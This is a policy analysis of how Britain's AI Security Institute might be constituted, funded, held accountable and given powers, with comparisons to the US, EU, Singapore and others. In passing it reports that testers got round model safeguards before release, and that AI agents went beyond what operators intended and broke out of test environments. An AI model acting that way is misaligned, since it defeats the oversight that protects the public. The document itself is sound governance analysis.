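Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was blunter on 6 December. He told the BBC that no single country could pass a law to control frontier AI, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He worried most that Britain might take a legal step and find it had, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, also reports his view that having rules but nobody to regulate is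 as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away.

Reynolds does not run AISI, which belongs to the Cabinet Office. His position is compatible with Narayan's if the government wants laws on incidents but not on testing. It is harder to reconcile with that of the chief of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, who had just called for testing before release to become the norm, although such a norm could be voluntary. Reynolds's comments also weakened one reason for companies to cooperate, because a minister who rules out compulsion can no longer threaten it.

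### A technical body without powers

Under the simplest of the three main designs, Parliament would establish AISI in law but give it no authority over companies. The Tony Blair Institute preferred this design because it thought developers would deal more openly with scientists than with an enforcer. The Act could protect AISI's research and its right to publish, but access to models would still depend on developers' consent.

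Such a body would need to be useful even when a developer turned it away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could prepare for this by helping British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and by developing Inspect, its free evaluation software, into an industry standard. Several other national institutes already use Inspect. AISI could also do more research on ways to verify claims about AI systems, where it might act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. They warn that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff, and that the work with British firms would need a political decision to widen its remit.

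This would make AISI less dependent on the companies' goodwill, and so freer to criticise them. It would not replace early access, because software and standards only help people test the models they can get. If a developer refused to share a dangerous model, the public would still have no independent assessment of it before its launch.

Without legal powers, an institute with full access to a model still can't stop its release. During the June debate, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including weaknesses that might let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had then advised companies on precautions. It isn't clear how serious Anthropic thought the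 weaknesses were or whether it fixed some of them before release. But on the peer's account, the voluntary system had given AISI everything it asked for, and the decision to release was still entirely the developer's.

### AISI as the regulator

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes to give that decision to AISI. The group, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, would make the institute an independent regulator under DSIT, the department it then belonged to. Companies would need three kinds of licence:

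- A training licence, for any developer that wants to train a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of computing. Applicants would have to explain how they would reduce the risks and shut down a system that became too dangerous.
- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud providers that can carry out more than 10^17 of these operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
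- An application licence, for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

Even at full capacity, a data centre at the compute threshold would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train a model at the training threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. ControlAI may intend this, since a developer could otherwise split the work between smaller sites, but the regulator would have to supervise many companies that have nothing to do with AISI's present work.

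An AI Security Board, supported by a scientific advisory group, would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application. The regulator would also enforce outright bans, including on systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and on systems that improve or develop other AI systems.

The second of those bans would put AISI in conflict with the companies it tests. AISI's directors told the prime minister in November that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. As soon as it became a regulator, the institute would have to decide whether to ban this practice by the same developers that now let it test their unreleased models. Supporters of the plan would reply that it is meant to force this decision, since a dangerous practice is still unacceptable when every company follows it.

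ControlAI's design does have a practical advantage, because AISI already employs people who can judge a safety claim, while a new regulator would have to compete for the same small group of experts. Narayan said in his October speech that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. Enforcing rules takes an institution with the relevant expertise, and in AI the British state has only one, AISI.

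AISI's staff could remain civil servants if it became a regulator. The Health and Safety Executive, which is a separate legal entity, enforces the law with civil servants. But a regulator needs more distance from ministers than an adviser does, because its decisions can cost a company a great deal of money and a minister may want to favour or punish that company. If AISI gained enforcement powers but remained a directorate, ministers who are also trying to attract investment would control those decisions.

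### A separate regulator with AISI as adviser

The third design keeps testing and enforcement in separate bodies. AISI would continue to evaluate models and advise the government, and another body would have the power to demand evidence and stop a release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most developed case for new powers in its report of 18 November 2026. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, had opened its inquiry five weeks earlier. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, at which MPs questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials.

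The MPs called AISI's work invaluable, but they said voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public testers and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The Fable case, if the peer described it correctly, is an example of such a disagreement.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework and made recommendations on each. Seven of them bear directly on AISI's work.

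Two of the gaps the committee wanted to remedy concern what testers can see: the lack of statutory powers for access to models, and the lack of independent verification of what companies say about safety. The two are linked because a right to check a company's claims is of little use to someone who can't examine the model.

Before a launch, developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe, and there are too few controls on how they train, contain and use it internally. The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, so a test scheduled for the weeks before a launch could have come too late.

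The other three would give the state a way to respond. The committee wanted mandatory incident reporting, a power to restrict or halt deployment, and stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is the obvious example, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The government's plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might cover incident reporting, at least for essential services, but would not address the other two measures.

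The remaining gaps are definitions of acceptable risk, rules on liability and protection for whistleblowers. The definitions logically come first, because a regulator cannot fairly halt a release unless someone has decided how much risk is too much.

The committee did not think a single law could do all this, so it described five approaches that might have to work together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, new criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked ministers to explain how existing and new legislation would fit together. A duty to prevent harm would resemble health and safety law, under which employers must protect people from risks without the regulator approving each decision in advance. Such a duty would probably need fewer officials than ControlAI's licences.

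The committee held that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and that research should inform them. AISI would therefore supply the evidence but would not decide. The committee's summary does not name the body that should hold the new powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a new body.

| | Technical body without powers | AISI as regulator | Separate regulator advised by AISI |
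|---|---|---|---|
| How AISI gets models | By agreement | By legal power | By agreement, with the regulator's powers in reserve |
| Who can stop a release in Britain | Only the developer | AISI's board | The regulator |
| What the developer risks by being open with AISI | Bad publicity | Refusal of a licence, or a shutdown | Enforcement, if AISI passes on what it learns |
| Main weakness | A company can refuse access or ignore the results | Companies may tell the testers as little as possible | Two bodies need the same scarce experts |

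### Whether enforcement would cost AISI its access

Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models because of a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This argument has two versions, and the evidence for each is different.

One version of this concern is that legal powers would damage trust between AISI and the companies whose models it tests. A company that volunteers a model may also provide engineers to explain it, early versions, or a copy without the usual safeguards. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require it to be helpful. If AISI could use what it learned to block a launch worth billions of pounds, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer. This is a strong objection to making AISI the regulator, but a weaker one to having a separate regulator, provided that the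 law limits what AISI can pass on. Parliament could, for example, let AISI warn the regulator of a serious danger but keep its other findings confidential, and require the regulator to gather its own evidence before acting. Companies might still not trust these limits, and the officials' fear seems to extend to any new regulator.

The other version, which is closer to what Reynolds said, is about Britain's limited bargaining power. The committee itself accepted that the firms behind most of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. If Britain imposed a burdensome duty, a developer could launch elsewhere and release its model in Britain later or not at all. Britain would then lose the use of the model as well as the chance to test it. The government is using frontier models to defend its computer systems, and two pilots have already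 helped it find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Depending on these models for security weakens Britain's position in a dispute over the terms of supply.

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies accept national rules on other products as a condition of entering a market, and the European Union has already given its AI Office enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models. But the EU is a larger market, so its example does not prove that Britain could copy its rules without loss. A developer would weigh the burden of a British test against the value of British customers. That burden would be modest if AISI ran the test quickly, and on models it would have seen anyway. ControlAI's licences would be much more burdensome.

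Supporters of compulsion also point out, correctly, that voluntary cooperation has proved fragile. AISI struggled to obtain some models in 2024 and lost access in September 2026, even though Britain had no regulator at either time to deter developers from cooperating. Denying AISI legal powers therefore does not guarantee that it will keep its access. Yet the 2026 episode is a poor argument for a British statute, because the obstacle was a request from the American government, which a British Act cannot overrule. The release of Fable 5 is a better argument, because AISI had access to the model but no power to act on what it found.

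Nobody has directly tested how companies would respond to a British legal duty, so both sides are relying on predictions. Ministers have an interest in the pessimistic prediction because it gives them a reason to avoid a difficult bill, while MPs who want a law have an interest in the optimistic one.

A reserve power might reduce the risk. Parliament could authorise ministers to make testing compulsory by regulation if a developer refused reasonable access, and ministers could leave the power unused while the voluntary system worked. The AI provisions of the Crime and Policing Act already take roughly this form. Cooperating companies would face no new burden, but any company thinking of stopping would know that ministers could respond within weeks instead of waiting years for a bill. If the Secretary of State held the power, AISI could remain a directorate or become a separate body without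 gaining an enforcement role.

This would still not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. When an American company keeps a model in the United States at its government's request, Britain needs an agreement with the US government, ideally one that sets in advance how long an American review can last before AISI's testing begins.

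## Accountability to Parliament and public trust

AISI cannot compel anyone, so its influence depends on whether people accept its findings. They might do so because an elected government backs the institute, because its science is good, or because it is independent of the companies it tests. A legal form that strengthens one of these sources of legitimacy can weaken another.

Democratic accountability comes from a chain of command that runs from the tester, through a minister, to Parliament. A directorate has the shortest chain. If AISI overlooked a dangerous capability, MPs would know which minister to question, and the minister could change how the institute worked. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee relied on the same principle in November when it said that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government.

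Technical credibility depends on whether other experts can check the work and find it sound. Staff, methods and publication matter more to it than legal form, and AISI has earned a good deal of credibility as a directorate. A non-departmental public body or a university might keep that credibility more easily, because fewer people would suspect a minister of influencing the results.

AISI's independence from the AI companies it judges depends on who funds it, what its staff own and where they expect to work next. No legal form guarantees that independence, though the civil service already has rules on private interests and a new body would have to write its own.

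The chain of command conflicts with technical credibility when a minister who will be blamed for a finding wants a say in how AISI presents it. Credibility is also hard to combine with independence from industry, because many of the people who best understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them. A government courting those companies can also use lawful instructions to bring its testers closer to them.

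### How a directorate answers to Parliament

AISI's director answers to the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, who answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. The permanent secretary is also the accounting officer for AISI's spending. A complication is that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

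Parliament hears about AISI mostly from ministers. In February 2025 Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed of its work. In an April 2026 written answer recorded in Hansard, Narayan said that AISI builds an evidence base on AI risks to inform the government's decisions. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons on 7 September about a series of cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including at least one that AISI had reported. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

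Select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who scrutinise policy and spending, can question AISI's staff directly. But under the Osmotherly Rules, the government's guidance for officials who give evidence, civil servants speak on behalf of their ministers, so AISI's director can tell MPs what a test found but is not free to say that ministers responded too slowly.

The prime minister's appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. Andy Burnham was the only witness before the committee, whose members chair other committees (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He read from AISI's letter, called the institute a "global asset" and took questions on what the government would do. Few public laboratories get their findings before Parliament so quickly or at such a high level. But the MPs could not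 question the two directors who wrote the letter about their evidence or how far they disagreed with each other.

### How a separate public body answers to Parliament

In a non-departmental public body, the chief executive answers to the board, the board answers to the sponsor department's minister, and the minister answers to Parliament. The chief executive is normally the accounting officer for the body's spending, though the sponsor department's permanent secretary still has to account for the grant.

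The people who run an independent public body can usually speak for it themselves. In September 2025 Matt Clifford and Ilan Gur, then the chair and chief executive of ARIA, answered 73 questions from MPs with no minister or departmental official giving evidence alongside them (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). If AISI were such a body, its head could disagree with the government in public, within whatever limits its framework document set.

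The disadvantage of an independent body is that a minister can decline to answer for its decisions. When MPs ask about its research, the minister can say that the board chose it, and when they ask why it lacks money, the board can say that the minister set the grant. A civil service directorate has no board, so its minister cannot shift responsibility to one.

An executive agency falls between the two, because its chief executive accounts personally for its spending but speaks for the minister on everything else.

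### Audit and freedom of information

The National Audit Office audits departments, executive agencies and most non-departmental public bodies. It can investigate whether they spend money well, but the National Audit Act 1983 bars it from questioning the merits of the policies they carry out. An institute's legal form mostly affects how much outsiders can see without such an investigation. AISI's spending is a small part of a large department's accounts. If it were a separate body, MPs could see its staff costs and its head's salary in its own accounts.

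The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for information it holds. The authority must normally reply within 20 working days. The Act covers directorates and executive agencies because they are part of a department. A new non-departmental public body is covered only if legislation adds it, and Parliament chose not to add ARIA.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, a department can use an exemption to withhold information about the formulation of government policy. An ordinary non-departmental public body must instead rely on an exemption that requires a designated senior person to reasonably believe that disclosure would harm the conduct of public affairs. Both must then weigh the public interest in disclosure. If the Information Commissioner orders a department to release information, a cabinet minister can sometimes override the order, though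 the courts have narrowed this power. AISI might therefore have to disclose slightly more if it left the department, provided that Parliament kept it under the Act.

| Legal form | Accounts | Freedom of information | Who answers a committee's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | Part of the department's | Covered as part of the department | Officials, on behalf of the minister |
| Executive agency | Its own | Covered as part of the department | The chief executive, on behalf of the minister except on spending |
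| Ordinary non-departmental public body | Its own | Covered if legislation lists it | Its chair and chief executive |
| Government-owned company | Its own | Covered if the government owns all of it | Its chair and chief executive |
| University host | Part of the university's | Covered through the university | The institute's head, with the minister answering for the grant |

These differences matter less for AISI's most sensitive work. Whatever a body's legal form, the Act exempts trade secrets, information companies supplied in confidence, and anything from the intelligence agencies. A journalist who asked for the full test results of an unreleased model would probably get very little from any of the bodies in the table. Requests about budgets, staffing or meetings with companies would be more likely to succeed.

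### The committee that waited for AISI

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI. The committee was finishing an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and had questioned its final panel, Narayan and two other ministers, on 8 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). AISI did not confirm the request for almost two months, and when it did, it offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

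The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that the meeting was central to the evidence the committee needed, and that "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September with a date in a week when Parliament was sitting, and sent a copy to Narayan, the institute's minister. On the same day, while the committee was still trying to arrange the meeting, Narayan cited AISI's work twice in his statement to the Commons about AI incidents.

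The delay is partly excusable. The government broke up DSIT within weeks of the request, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported on 21 July, and AISI changed directors in August. The Institute for Government had warned that moving responsibilities around would "lead to a loss of focus". An email lost in the upheaval is a more likely explanation than a decision to avoid MPs. But ministers caused the upheaval, and nobody above AISI in the chain of command appears to have noticed that a committee was waiting.

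AISI did eventually appear. The renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published on 22 September, announced that the committee had also invited AISI to a public session on 13 October. The next day Narayan told Byrne that he welcomed the hearing and that the risks of advanced AI deserved "serious scrutiny". De Zoete gave evidence about three months after the original request. The witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that he appeared with Cat Little, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, a director general at the business department.

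The seating suited a directorate, because MPs could ask de Zoete about the science and his superiors about policy. It produced at least one useful answer. Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act on AI risks, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement of its new inquiry.

The committee had to rely partly on persistence, because AISI is outside its formal remit. The House of Commons appointed it to examine the business department and that department's public bodies, but AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, which normally answers to a committee that specialises in public administration. Narayan's joint post reduces this problem, and committees often follow a subject across departments. Even so, AISI's move to the centre of government took it away from the committees that know most about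 AI. An Act could fix this by requiring the institute's head to appear before a named committee each year, and ministers could promise the same now without changing the institute's legal form.

### ARIA's chair and Anthropic

ARIA has more legal protection from ministers than AISI does, but in the same week it had a worse problem with industry. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a job as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and he intended to keep the ARIA post.

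The department that sponsors ARIA learned of this on 31 July, more than a month before the public did. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told MPs that officials had assessed Clifford's conflicts of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and decided they were manageable. In August the interim permanent secretary agreed that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company.

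Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan that it created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, how it was protecting confidence in ARIA's independence, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone withdraw from particular decisions.

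Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the Guardian described him as forced out by senior MPs, while he presented the decision as his own. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

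Byrne then put six questions to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job, what the arrangement with the department contained, and whether officials had considered how it would look to the public. He also asked the government to publish its assessment and review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies, and complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

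McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September with stricter terms for the remaining weeks. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while Clifford was chair, and Clifford could not use the post to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. He had to consider whether the company's public positions conflicted with his duties. ARIA would report to the department every fortnight, and officials would review how the new department handled conflicts of interest in general.

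This was a fairly full answer to the question about safeguards. But McDonald did not publish the original assessment or explain why officials had thought the August terms sufficient. He also did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage. That was probably Onwurah's most important question, because the answer would apply to every later case.

The ban on partnerships also meant that ARIA had to give up possible work because of its chair's other job. According to The Next Web, ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, so its chair had gone to work for one of its suppliers. ARIA and Anthropic replied that ARIA's executives had handled those dealings, that Clifford had neither taken part in them nor seen them, and that outside lawyers were involved. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

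Independence from ministers did not keep ARIA free of ties to industry, and may have made such ties more likely. A separate body needs a board, and most board members work part-time and have careers elsewhere. For experts on advanced AI, those careers are often at AI companies. A full-time civil servant could hardly represent Anthropic to foreign governments while running a public laboratory.

Parliament enforced accountability quickly in this case. Clifford resigned two days after Onwurah's letter, whereas AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. Press attention and embarrassment over a well-known person probably explain more of that difference than the two bodies' legal forms.

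### AISI's own links with industry

AISI's permanent staff must follow the civil service's general rules on conflicts of interest. They may not use their position to further private interests, and they must declare shares or business interests that their official work could benefit. The department can then tell them to sell the shares or keep away from certain work. These rules apply to an engineer who joins from OpenAI with stock in the company, but her managers decide what she must do about it. The rules do not specify whether she can test OpenAI's models, or a competitor's, if she keeps the stock.

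Part-time leaders need separate arrangements. AISI's first chair was a technology investor, so the kind of question MPs asked about Clifford could also arise at a directorate.

The hearing on 13 October showed that a small circle of people connects government, AISI and the AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI, spoke on the opening panel. Lord Booth-Smith, who represented Anthropic on the second panel, had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. De Zoete, who spoke for AISI on the third, had been Sunak's AI adviser. Sunak has since taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. Clifford helped to build the taskforce that became AISI.

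Critics see a danger in these moves between government and industry even when everyone follows the rules. Tom Brake, director of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to be cautious. Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, said that rebuilding trust required a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens. SCL reported that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had already warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it.

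AISI can reasonably argue that it could not do its job without people who have worked at frontier companies. If it refused to hire them, it could not have hired Irving, and its tests would probably be worse. Former employees are also not always loyal to the companies they left. The witnesses who spoke alongside Irving included people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. They were among the companies' sharpest critics that day.

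That defence is stronger for past jobs than for present interests. The public benefits from a tester's experience at OpenAI but not from her OpenAI shares. Without changing its legal form, AISI could ban its evaluators from holding shares in any company whose models it tests, and publish a register of senior staff's interests. Job offers are harder to deal with, because a researcher can want a future employer's approval long before there is anything to declare.

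Inspecting developers more closely could make this problem worse. When Burnham called in November for independent checks on developers, he told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". They would see far more than they could from outside, but they would also work every day among the people they were judging, in offices the company controlled.

Even outside experts can need a company's permission to publish. At the same hearing, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that his principles drew on conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic. A government would need to settle who decides what its testers can publish before it embeds them in a company.

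### What the public might want

Both sides of the argument about AISI's legal form appeal to public trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that Britain will not get the full benefit of AI unless people trust it, and that recent incidents, such as AI agents breaking out of test environments, had damaged that trust. This is a good reason to want competent public testing, but not evidence that people would trust a ministry's laboratory more or less than a separate body.

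Politicians also invoke public opinion without giving figures. In a debate on 4 June 2026, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The remark was about AI policy as a whole, so it suggests that the public may want more than the government is offering, but it is not evidence of who the public thinks should employ the testers.

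A survey would have to be unusually specific to help a government choose between a civil service unit and an independent public body. If it asked whether people trusted "the government" or "independent experts" to oversee AI, AISI would fit both answers. Naming the legal forms would not help much more, since even departmental officials have been unsure how the main types of public body differ. People could more easily say whether a minister should be able to delay a test result, whether a tester should be allowed to own shares in an AI company, and whom they would blame if a model the state had examined later caused harm.

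## Where other countries placed their institutes

The UK put its AI safety institute in a ministry. Other governments have used public agencies, research laboratories and universities, or divided the work among several existing bodies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something close to one: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. South Korea and India have since joined them.

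The American and European institutes are inside government, like AISI. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. The institute has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

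Japan, South Korea and Singapore placed their institutes in bodies outside their ministries. Japan's is at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on computer security and technical skills. But the government established it under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, at the centre of government, so its direction still comes from close to ministers. South Korea's institute is at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory, and Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University.

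The other three countries have mixed arrangements. Canada has an office in its federal industry ministry, but partners outside the ministry do much of the research. France links several existing public bodies, including its cyber security agency and the computing research institute Inria, in a network that has no legal personality of its own. India has a hub in its national AI programme, and partner institutions do the research.

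| Institute | Host | Employer of staff | Headcount | Budget | Powers over companies | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Federal government | About a dozen in 2024 | $10 million a year | None | By agreement, including before release |
| European Union | European Commission | The Commission | More than 140 | €46.5 million to set up | Can demand information and changes, and impose fines | By law where necessary |
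| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Mainly the agency | Unclear | Unclear | None | By agreement |
| South Korea | ETRI | The laboratory | Unclear | Unclear | None | By agreement |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | The university | Unclear | $37 million to set up in 2022 | None | By agreement |
| Canada | Industry ministry, with research partners | The ministry and its partners | Unclear | C$50 million, announced in 2024 | None | By agreement |
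| France | Network of public bodies | Each member body | Unclear | Unclear | None of its own | By agreement |
| India | National AI programme, with partner institutions | The programme and its partners | Unclear | Unclear | None | By agreement |

"By agreement" means that a developer can refuse, and the institute may not have tested any unreleased model. The budgets are hard to compare because the American figure is annual, the Canadian one is a total, and the figures for Singapore and the EU are set-up costs. The EU's headcount includes lawyers, economists and people who promote AI in health care, so it is a poor guide to how many staff can test a model.

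### The American center and the White House

The US announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain. A year later, according to Araujo and colleagues, it had around a dozen staff and $10 million. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, four months after Britain also dropped the word "safety". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported at the end of September that the president would officially rename AI, and the center accordingly became CAISSI by 12 October.

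NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's present duties. The center is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in systems from rival countries. Unusually for a testing laboratory, it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, so it is expected both to test American models and to defend them abroad.

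The center is small but has good access to companies' models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. They build on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). American companies evidently open their models to an American tester for reasons other than its budget.

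CAISI has been much less successful at keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent director in November. Other staff have left too, though no public headcount shows how many. AISI also had three directors in little more than a year, but they led a far larger organisation.

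While the leadership was changing, control moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on a report by the news site The Information, gives the fullest chronology. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, head of science and technology policy Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center jointly. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

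In November, ABC News described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under either account, the center formally remained part of NIST, and whom its leaders answered to could change without a new legal form or approval from Congress.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Others think that being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Supporters of AISI's position in the Cabinet Office could make a similar argument. Britain did provide extra money in the October Budget, but there was no sign of any in America by November.

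The center's publications have also changed. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote on 10 June that the administration had told the center to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. ABC News overstated the change when it said that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after the reported order. The center is also taking comments until February 2027 on NIST draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. The evidence fits a narrower restriction, under which the center can still publish on methods and at least some Chinese models but keeps its results on leading American models private.

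If that is right, the American public has lost the reports it would most want, those on the models most Americans use. Freedom of information requests have not made up for this loss. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the national cyber director's office declined to give the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, key documents on the voluntary testing scheme. The nonprofit had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September.

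In June 2026, the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the center harder to abolish. Unless the bill also covered appointments and publication, it would not stop the president's staff from managing the center or restore the missing reports. Congress would also have to provide the money separately, since an authorisation only permits it to do so.

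### A laboratory inside a university

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with the equivalent of $37 million. This route was much quicker than founding a new body because the centre already had premises, researchers and an employer.

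The government had committed the $37 million two years earlier for research on trust in digital technology more broadly, not for testing frontier models. Araujo and colleagues could not establish how much the centre received after its change of role. They listed research as its only main activity, while the British, American and Japanese institutes all carried out evaluations. They also found too little information to say whether the centre had become an institute of the same kind or had mostly gained a new title.

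A government can quickly designate an existing laboratory as its AI safety institute, but the laboratory still has the staff it hired for its previous purpose. It must recruit evaluators, buy computing power and persuade foreign companies to cooperate, just as a new institute would.

The university host helps with recruitment because researchers can continue their academic careers, including teaching and publishing. The government's influence comes mainly from funding and from its power to transfer the institute's designation to another host. Without the designation, the laboratory would continue as an academic centre, but the state would no longer have its institute.

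A university-based institute is less suitable when it has to act for the state. Araujo and colleagues expected the centre to represent Singapore at the first meeting of the international network of institutes in November 2024. A university researcher can discuss test methods with foreign scientists as well as an official can, and perhaps more freely, but is less able to promise that the government will act on a finding.

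South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which has closer ties to government than a university does. ETRI exists to do research for the state, so it may find it easier to take on sensitive work. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. This gives the institute's work some basis in law without making it a separate legal body, but the protection is weaker than if the law required the minister to operate one.

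### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The AI Office tests models, enforces the EU's AI Act, and promotes the use of AI in European industry, jobs that Britain keeps apart. The organisation chart in the European Commission's *European AI Office* shows six units, including one for AI safety, one for regulation and compliance, and others for innovation and for AI in health. A lead scientific adviser and an international adviser work alongside them. The office is legally part of the Commission, so its powers over companies belong to the Commission.

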